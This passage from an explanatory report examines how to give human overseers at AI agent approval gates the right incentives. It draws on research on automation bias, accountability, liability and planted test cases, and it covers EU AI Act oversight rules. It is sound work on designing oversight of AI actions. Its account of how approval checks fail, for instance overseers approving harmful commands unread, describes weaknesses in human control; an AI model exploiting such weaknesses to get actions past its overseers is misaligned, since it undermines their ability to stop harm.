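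At most approval gates, however, a miss is far worse than a false alarm, and an equal bonus for every correct decision moves the ratio of their costs towards 1. In the earlier worked example, where 2% of actions are harmful, an overseer who bears both costs in full has a β of 0.49 and catches 91% of harmful actions. Adding a bonus of 10 units per correct decision raises β to 4.9 and reduces the share caught to 58%. For an overseer who bears all of the delay but only a twentieth of the harm, the same bonus raises β from 9.8 to about 36 and reduces the share caught from 44% to about 21%.

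A bonus for correct decisions also gives overseers little reason to read carefully when harm is rare. In this example, 2% of actions are harmful, so an overseer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. Careful reading with a d′ of 2 raises this to about 98.2%, which earns the overseer the bonus on only two more actions per thousand. If half of the actions were harmful, careful reading would raise accuracy from 50% to 84%.

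The experiments were closer to the second case. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues used to measure accuracy were wrong, so a participant who accepted all of them would have been right only 43% of the time. If a bonus changes little when checking helps this much, a similar bonus should change even less at an approval gate where nearly every action is harmless.

Performance pay also can't make up for a lack of knowledge. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Someone who doesn't understand the rules could study the table for much longer and still accept the wrong figure. Holstein and colleagues cite research which found that performance pay improved the quality of online workers' output only on tasks where extra effort helps.

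Skill and better evidence affected the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' raters more than money did. Unassisted accuracy on the difficult sentences was 67.3% in an earlier round and 74.1% in a later one, when many raters had more practice. Search results and quotations from relevant websites, without the fact-checker's verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3% in the earlier round but no longer helped by the later one. The evidence for the effect of practice is weaker than the evidence for the effect of search results and quotations, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to practise.

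### Accountability and automation bias

Employers can also give people a stake by making them answer for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend partly on accountability. Much of the research behind this idea comes from 1990s studies in simulated cockpits.

Skitka's *Automation* describes one of these simulations, in which 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half also had an automated aid that gave instructions. The aid was usually right, but it gave no instruction for six events and the wrong one for six others. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

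Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to mention, while students without it missed 0.2 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. They guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, so they did not overrate it, as the true figure was 94%. Overall, they still made more correct responses than students without it.

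It is less clear whether accountability reduces these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. The experimenters found this pattern only afterwards, so it can't show whether a sense of responsibility made these pilots careful or careful pilots are more likely to feel responsible.

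Skitka, Mosier and Burdick got a clearer result in an experiment published in 2000, in which participants made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins cites this experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but doubts whether older findings apply to today's automation, because many of them are about people dealing with other people. Professional pilots may also have less room to improve than laboratory participants, because they already have to answer for their work.

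#### Answering for the result or for the method

People can be held accountable for the outcome of a decision or for the process they used to reach it. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock write that experimental psychologists have mostly favoured process accountability, but they argue that this research has blind spots.

de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the benefit depends on the task. In three studies, people judged cases from several pieces of information. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each piece of information counted separately, as when adding up points. It had no such advantage when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Many commands at an approval gate are of the second kind,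 since the same deletion can be harmless or disastrous depending on whether a backup exists.

Even the benefit for simple tasks is uncertain. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023) found that having to justify the process changed neither people's accuracy nor their judgement strategies. Asking overseers to explain their approvals may therefore not improve their decisions.

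#### Telling doctors who is responsible

Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested accountability with a current AI system, GPT-5.2. Their analysis covers 96 Chinese physicians who diagnosed ten written cases. For each case, physicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice, and could change their answer if the AI disagreed. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that responsibility was shared equally with the AI's developers. A "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed. A control group received no statement about responsibility.

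| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | No real difference (p = 0.93) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | Possibly worse (p = 0.07) |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | Better (p = 0.004) |

Making physicians fully responsible did not help, perhaps because they already felt fully responsible, as doctors usually are for their diagnoses. Physicians who read that responsibility was shared equally may have relaxed, as people did in the safety game. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible physicians felt, so this explanation is untested.

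Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups both changed their diagnoses more often than those in the control group, but the equal group ended up less accurate than the control group and the dynamic group more accurate. A greater readiness to follow the AI can't explain both results. The dynamic group may have become better at telling good advice from bad, but the published averages don't separate the two kinds of advice. Physicians in the dynamic group also reported a lower mental load, so their higher accuracy doesn't seem to come from harder work.

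The improvement may also have had nothing to do with responsibility. A neutral message such as "You and the AI disagree. Please check again" might have worked just as well, but no group received one. The groups had only 24 physicians each, and the cases were invented, so nobody could be sued over a wrong diagnosis.

### Who gets blamed for rejecting AI advice

Real liability depends on how judges and juries treat a doctor who followed or rejected an AI system's advice. Too few such cases have reached court to learn from, so researchers have asked people to decide hypothetical ones.

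Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, wrote a case about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings from 1,202 American adults by the dose the patient received.

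| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The patient suffered harm in all four versions. Following the AI's recommendation raised the doctor's rating by about 0.4 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.3. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, these two effects largely offset each other, so accepting or rejecting the advice made little difference to the rating.

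An earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, also found that giving standard care and following the AI each made people judge the doctor less liable. Tacconelli and colleagues got a similar result from 248 German physicians, whose opinions matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The physicians rated accepting the AI's advice to give a standard dose at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31.

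If doctors expect to be judged like this, they know they can point to the AI if they accept its bad advice but will have to explain why if they reject its good advice. For an overseer, this means the share of a miss they bear (s_M) falls relative to their share of a false alarm (s_F), so β rises and they approve more. Liability could therefore make overseers more lenient, whereas in the earlier research on lawsuits it mostly made doctors more cautious.

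None of these participants was treating a patient, so the experiments measure blame, not how doctors respond to it. In other settings, legal risk does lead doctors to order more tests, and *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) cites research in which it also influenced how often they referred patients to specialists. But a difference of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is modest, and real jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case before they decide.

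Blame also depends on what jurors know about the AI's error rates. 2 Minute Medicine summarises an experiment in which 1,334 people considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. They were less likely to side with the patient if they learned how often the AI's alarms and all-clears were wrong. A radiologist has good reason to overrule an alarm from an AI system that raises many false ones, but jurors can take this into account only if they are told about the false alarms.

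The order in which a radiologist and an AI read a scan can also affect blame. In a further experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 282 people read about an AI system that had flagged a scan as abnormal. In one version, as Penn State describes it, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and then read it again, and participants were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable. This pattern of blame gives radiologists a selfish reason to look at the evidence independently, which a simple bonus for accuracy often fails to do. But AJMC (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether reading twice also protects a radiologist when the AI misses an abnormality.

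## Ways to arrange an overseer's stake

An employer who wants better approvals can change how much the overseer loses by wrongly approving or wrongly blocking an action, or let someone else decide how much evidence is needed to block one. The ratio of the two losses affects the overseer's threshold, and their size affects how much effort the overseer puts into reviewing, so an arrangement that corrects the threshold can fail to improve effort, and vice versa.

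### Equal shares of both errors

An overseer who bears the same share of the loss from both kinds of error has the right approval threshold, but if that share is small, careful reading is hardly worth the effort. The shares also become unequal if some harm is never discovered. To keep the overseer's average loss the same, the employer has to divide the penalty by the fraction of harms it traces. The table uses the worked example, in which approving a harmful action causes a loss of 100 units, each equal to five minutes' work.

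| Harms the employer traces | Penalty per traced harm, full share | Penalty per traced harm, a twentieth share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 units (8 hours' work) | 5 units (25 minutes) |
| One in ten | 1,000 units (83 hours) | 50 units (4 hours) |
| One in a hundred | 10,000 units (830 hours) | 500 units (42 hours) |

Nobody could pay the full-share penalty for a much larger harm. If an agent deletes a customer database worth 100,000 units, or about four years of one person's work, and the employer traces one such harm in ten, the penalty would have to be about 40 years' work. An employee who can lose at most ten months' pay (20,000 units) bears only 2% of the harm on average. If they also bear all of the delay from needless blocks, their β is 50 times too high.

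The employer could correct the threshold by relieving the overseer of 98% of the delay, for example by extending deadlines when a block holds up work, but the overseer would then have little reason to read. A full stake would also require higher pay, because even an overseer who uses the best threshold in the worked example loses 430 units per 1,000 actions, or about 36 hours of work, and few people would take the job otherwise.

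### Liability for approved harm only

An employer might instead penalise harmful approvals but not needless blocks. Overseers then block actions needlessly. The overseer in the worked example who bears all of the harm does so even though they also bear a tenth of the delay.

This kind of liability also affects who wants the job. Over 1,000 actions, that overseer loses 80 units by reading carefully and 98 by blocking everything unread. The 18-unit difference equals only 90 minutes of work, so the job is almost as attractive to someone who can't judge commands as to someone who can. If the overseer bore full shares of both errors, the difference would be 550 units, or about 46 hours of work, and people who can't judge commands would have good reason not to take the job.

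A large penalty might also put off skilled engineers who have other job offers and savings to lose, while people with few assets would have less to fear. These predictions apply to people who think mainly about money, and many people choose jobs for other reasons.

Liability can also make harm harder to trace, because an overseer who realises they approved something harmful has a reason to keep quiet about it. The damage may get worse while they stay silent.

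### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

Rewarding good results has a different problem, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system makes fewer mistakes, paying people enough to keep checking it costs more. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends this result to a wider range of payment rules.

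In their model, a worker checks an AI system's output and chooses how much effort to make, e, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, e is also the chance of catching a mistake, and the effort feels as bad as losing e²/2. If the AI is wrong with probability p and each correct result earns the worker R, a little more effort increases expected pay at a rate of pR and feels worse at a rate of e. The worker therefore chooses

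e = p × R

R must be 0.5/p for the worker to catch half of the mistakes. The table applies this to an employer who loses 100 from each mistake that gets through.

| AI results that are wrong | Payment needed per correct result | Value of catching half the mistakes, per result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 2% | 25 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.05 |

The employer makes this payment on nearly every result, because nearly every result is correct whether or not anyone checked it. Checking just about pays for itself when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. At 2%, the employer spends about 25 to gain 1. Spot checks don't help, because a worker who accepts everything unread will usually pass them. Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated rules based only on accuracy can slow the rise in pay but can't stop it.

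Their proof assumes the employer can't take money away from workers. If it could fine them for each missed mistake, it would need fines of 5, 25 and 500 in the three cases, but the average fine would stay at 0.25 per result because missed mistakes would become rarer. The expense would be manageable, but a single fine could be more than a worker could pay, as with the penalty for the deleted database.

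According to Knowledge at Wharton, the paradox could lead a company to delay using better AI, stop checking and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar effect in investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the worker's pay has to rise.

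In these models, workers care only about pay and effort. The people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues worked hard without a bonus, so some employers may get more checking than the models predict. But those participants had many errors to find, unlike someone who reviews a very reliable agent.

### Planted test cases

An employer can plant mistakes for people to find without using a worse AI system. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screeners whether they noticed them.

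Yin and colleagues propose a similar system, with a bonus for each planted mistake that a worker corrects. If the employer plants mistakes in 5% of tasks and pays 10 for each correction, then e = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the worker catches half of the mistakes, real or planted, and the employer pays an average of 0.25 per task in bonuses. This average stays the same however rare real mistakes become.

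At an approval gate, however, an overseer could collect every bonus by blocking everything. The workers in the model have to supply the right answer, whereas an overseer only has to say no. The employer therefore also needs test cases that it knows are harmless. If an overseer has nothing else at stake and sees equal numbers of harmful and harmless tests,

β = (penalty for blocking a harmless test)/(penalty for approving a harmful test)

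In the worked example, making the second penalty about twice the first would produce the best threshold, 0.49. Neither penalty has to be large, and the employer doesn't have to trace any real harm.

Overseers who already bear the delay from real blocks need a stronger incentive. If one prompt in 20 were a harmful test, a penalty of about 36 units, or three hours' work, for approving it would bring the overseer who bears all of the delay and a twentieth of the harm to the best threshold. An employer who punished only real harms and traced one in ten of them would need a penalty of 1,000 units.

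The employer can also use tests to measure how often an overseer makes each kind of error, and from that estimate their sensitivity and threshold, but this takes time. Someone who reviews 100 prompts a day, five of which are harmful tests, needs about a month of working days to see 100 of those tests. Even then, the estimate of their hit rate could be off by ten percentage points.

Frequent tests also make harmful commands less rare, raising their share of all prompts from 2% to about 7% in this example. Quick feedback on the tests would counteract the lesson that approving always turns out well.

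The method works only if people can't recognise the tests. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing mistakes that people have caught before. Past mistakes look realistic, but a collection of them leaves out any that everyone missed. Overseers may also get better only at spotting the kinds of danger that the employer thought to plant. If they assume that any alarming command is a test, and think a test has no consequences for them, they may take less care.

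It is uncertain how well planted tests would work with real overseers. Yin and colleagues estimate that their method could cut the budget for some data-labelling projects by 70% to 80%, but they simulated the workers' behaviour. Planting tests is also more awkward in a developer's own project than in a hired reviewer's queue, because a fake command can interrupt real work and a developer who hasn't agreed to tests may stop trusting what the prompts show.

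### Judging the review instead of the outcome

Penalties for real harm depend heavily on luck. In the worked example, an overseer who reviews 1,000 actions approves about two harmful ones if they use the best threshold, and about 11 if they bear all of the delay and a twentieth of the harm. If one harm in ten is traced to the overseer who approved it, about a sixth of the overseers who use the best threshold will have a harm traced to them, and about a third of the others will not.

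An employer can have a colleague review some of an overseer's decisions and judge whether each was reasonable given what the prompt showed. The colleague can review blocks as well as approvals, so that needless blocking also counts against the overseer. The colleague shouldn't know how each decision turned out, because a reasonable approval that ended badly tends to look careless.

A random sample would contain few informative cases. If the colleague examined 50 of the second overseer's approvals, there would be only a 44% chance that any were harmful. Picking commands that were hard to judge, or combining this method with planted tests, would be better.

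Judging overseers on how they review encourages visible effort, which may not be the effort that catches harm. If the employer measures how long each prompt stays open, overseers can leave it open while they do something else. Research on process accountability is also mixed.

### Letting someone else set the threshold

An employer can also have a manager, rather than the overseer, set the threshold. The overseer could rate how dangerous each command looks from 0 to 100, and the manager could decide which ratings lead to a block. In the worked example, one overseer bears all of the delay and a twentieth of the harm. Moving that overseer to the best threshold would cut the total loss from 1,130 to 430 units, provided they read and rated the commands as carefully as before.

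Gaube and colleagues recommend a division of work that would suit this arrangement. Some people stop individual outputs, while others, in a "systemic" layer of oversight, look for patterns across many decisions and redesign the system or the task. The second group can see how often each error occurs and how much harm it does, which someone handling one prompt at a time usually can't.

The overseer's private interests can still affect the ratings. An overseer who is delayed by each block has a reason to rate doubtful commands as safe. The employer could discourage this by rewarding accurate ratings on planted tests. Similarly, a manager judged on output may set a lenient threshold for everyone.

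Moving the decision also gives the overseer no new reason to read, and may weaken their existing one. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, which describes research by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, warns that people may put in less effort when an AI system has too much authority. Overseers might react the same way to a rule that overrides their judgement.

### Fewer and weightier approvals

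Overseers have more reason to read each prompt if a larger share of prompts need their judgement. Suppose a filter sends the overseer only 100 of the 1,000 actions in the worked example, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones. For an overseer who bears all of the delay and a twentieth of the harm, careful reading would then be worth 0.54 units per action, or almost three minutes. Without the filter, it is worth 0.03 units, or less than nine seconds.

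The overseer's best private threshold would also become much stricter, because harmful actions would make up 16% of what they saw. They would catch about 13 of the 16 harmful actions they reviewed, and the total cost would fall from 1,130 units to about 680, even though the filter let four harmful actions through without review. If the selected actions were harder to judge, and the overseer's d′ fell from 2 to 1, the total cost would still fall to about 950. In both cases, the overseer's stake would be as lopsided as before.

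Knowledge at Wharton makes the related recommendation that companies prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating people through the job. These measures all help overseers stay attentive, whatever they stand to lose.

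The number of approvals can matter more than the quality of each one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI tools triple the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

Reviewing less may erode the skill that reviewing requires. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a workplace in which people learn from the AI's failures and forget through lack of practice. If φ is how fast they learn, γ how fast they forget and π the AI's failure rate, the share of cases they have to work on themselves to keep their skill is

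h = γ/(φπ + γ)

If people learn as fast as they forget, h is 91% when the AI fails 10% of the time and 98% when it fails 2%. Better AI therefore leaves less room for delegation. But this version of the model assumes that people learn nothing from checking correct output. If checking it teaches them half as much as finding a failure, h is about 65% at the higher failure rate and 66% at the lower one. The problem still exists, as the paper points out, but it hardly gets worse as the AI improves.

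### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates the conditions in which overseers work more than their incentives. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires companies that develop high-risk systems to give overseers the understanding and controls they need. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt if this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

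The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may pose a serious enough risk, report serious incidents and generally keep its logs for at least six months. An employer could use the logs to trace harmful approvals, but they may already have been deleted if a leak surfaces after a year.

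Article 26, like Article 14, doesn't specify what overseers should stand to lose, so a deployer could comply by appointing a well-trained person who has a stop button but whose incentives all favor approval. The Act penalizes "operators", such as providers and deployers. This gives companies a stake in good oversight but lets them decide how much of that stake to pass on to employees.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some AI systems for hiring and public benefits. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act*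 (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards.

Many people who approve AI actions will remain outside these rules. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the Act doesn't require private users to oversee the AI they use. A developer running a coding agent on a personal laptop therefore has no duty under the Act to read its approval requests.

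### Blame without control

Even an incentive that works may be unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people often blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation much as the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

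One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators concluded from the readings they had that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that the designers, managers and regulators who had put them in that position shared the responsibility.

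A coding agent's user can be in a similar position. If the approval prompt shows a routine-looking command without explaining what it will do, the user's approval is weak evidence of how careful they were. Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time, so an overseer who does the same may be no more careless than most people. Punishing that overseer lets an employer avoid asking whether the approval step was useful.

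Some overseers have enough control to deserve blame. An overseer who approves a dangerous command unread, despite having the time and knowledge to recognise the danger and the ability to stop it, has wronged whoever it harmed. Excusing everyone because systems are complex would leave the victims with nobody to hold responsible. Personal responsibility can also give overseers a reason to demand better information or refuse to approve what they don't understand, if they can do so without risking their jobs.

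Sterz and colleagues offer a way to tell these cases apart by arguing that three of their conditions for effective oversight (power, knowledge and self-control) are also enough to make an overseer morally responsible. An overseer whose stop button doesn't work has only a "pseudo-option". Penalising someone who lacks any of the three would be unfair and useless. Before penalising an overseer, an employer should therefore establish that a careful person with the same information and time could have caught the mistake.

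Developers and employers can usually pay more than an overseer, and they decide how a gate works. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out that responsibility for agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. They say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and call for stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

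The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a rule could lead developers to build safer agents and more informative approval prompts, but much would depend on how courts treated actions the user had approved. If approval protected developers from liability, they would have a reason to add more prompts even if nobody could judge them properly.
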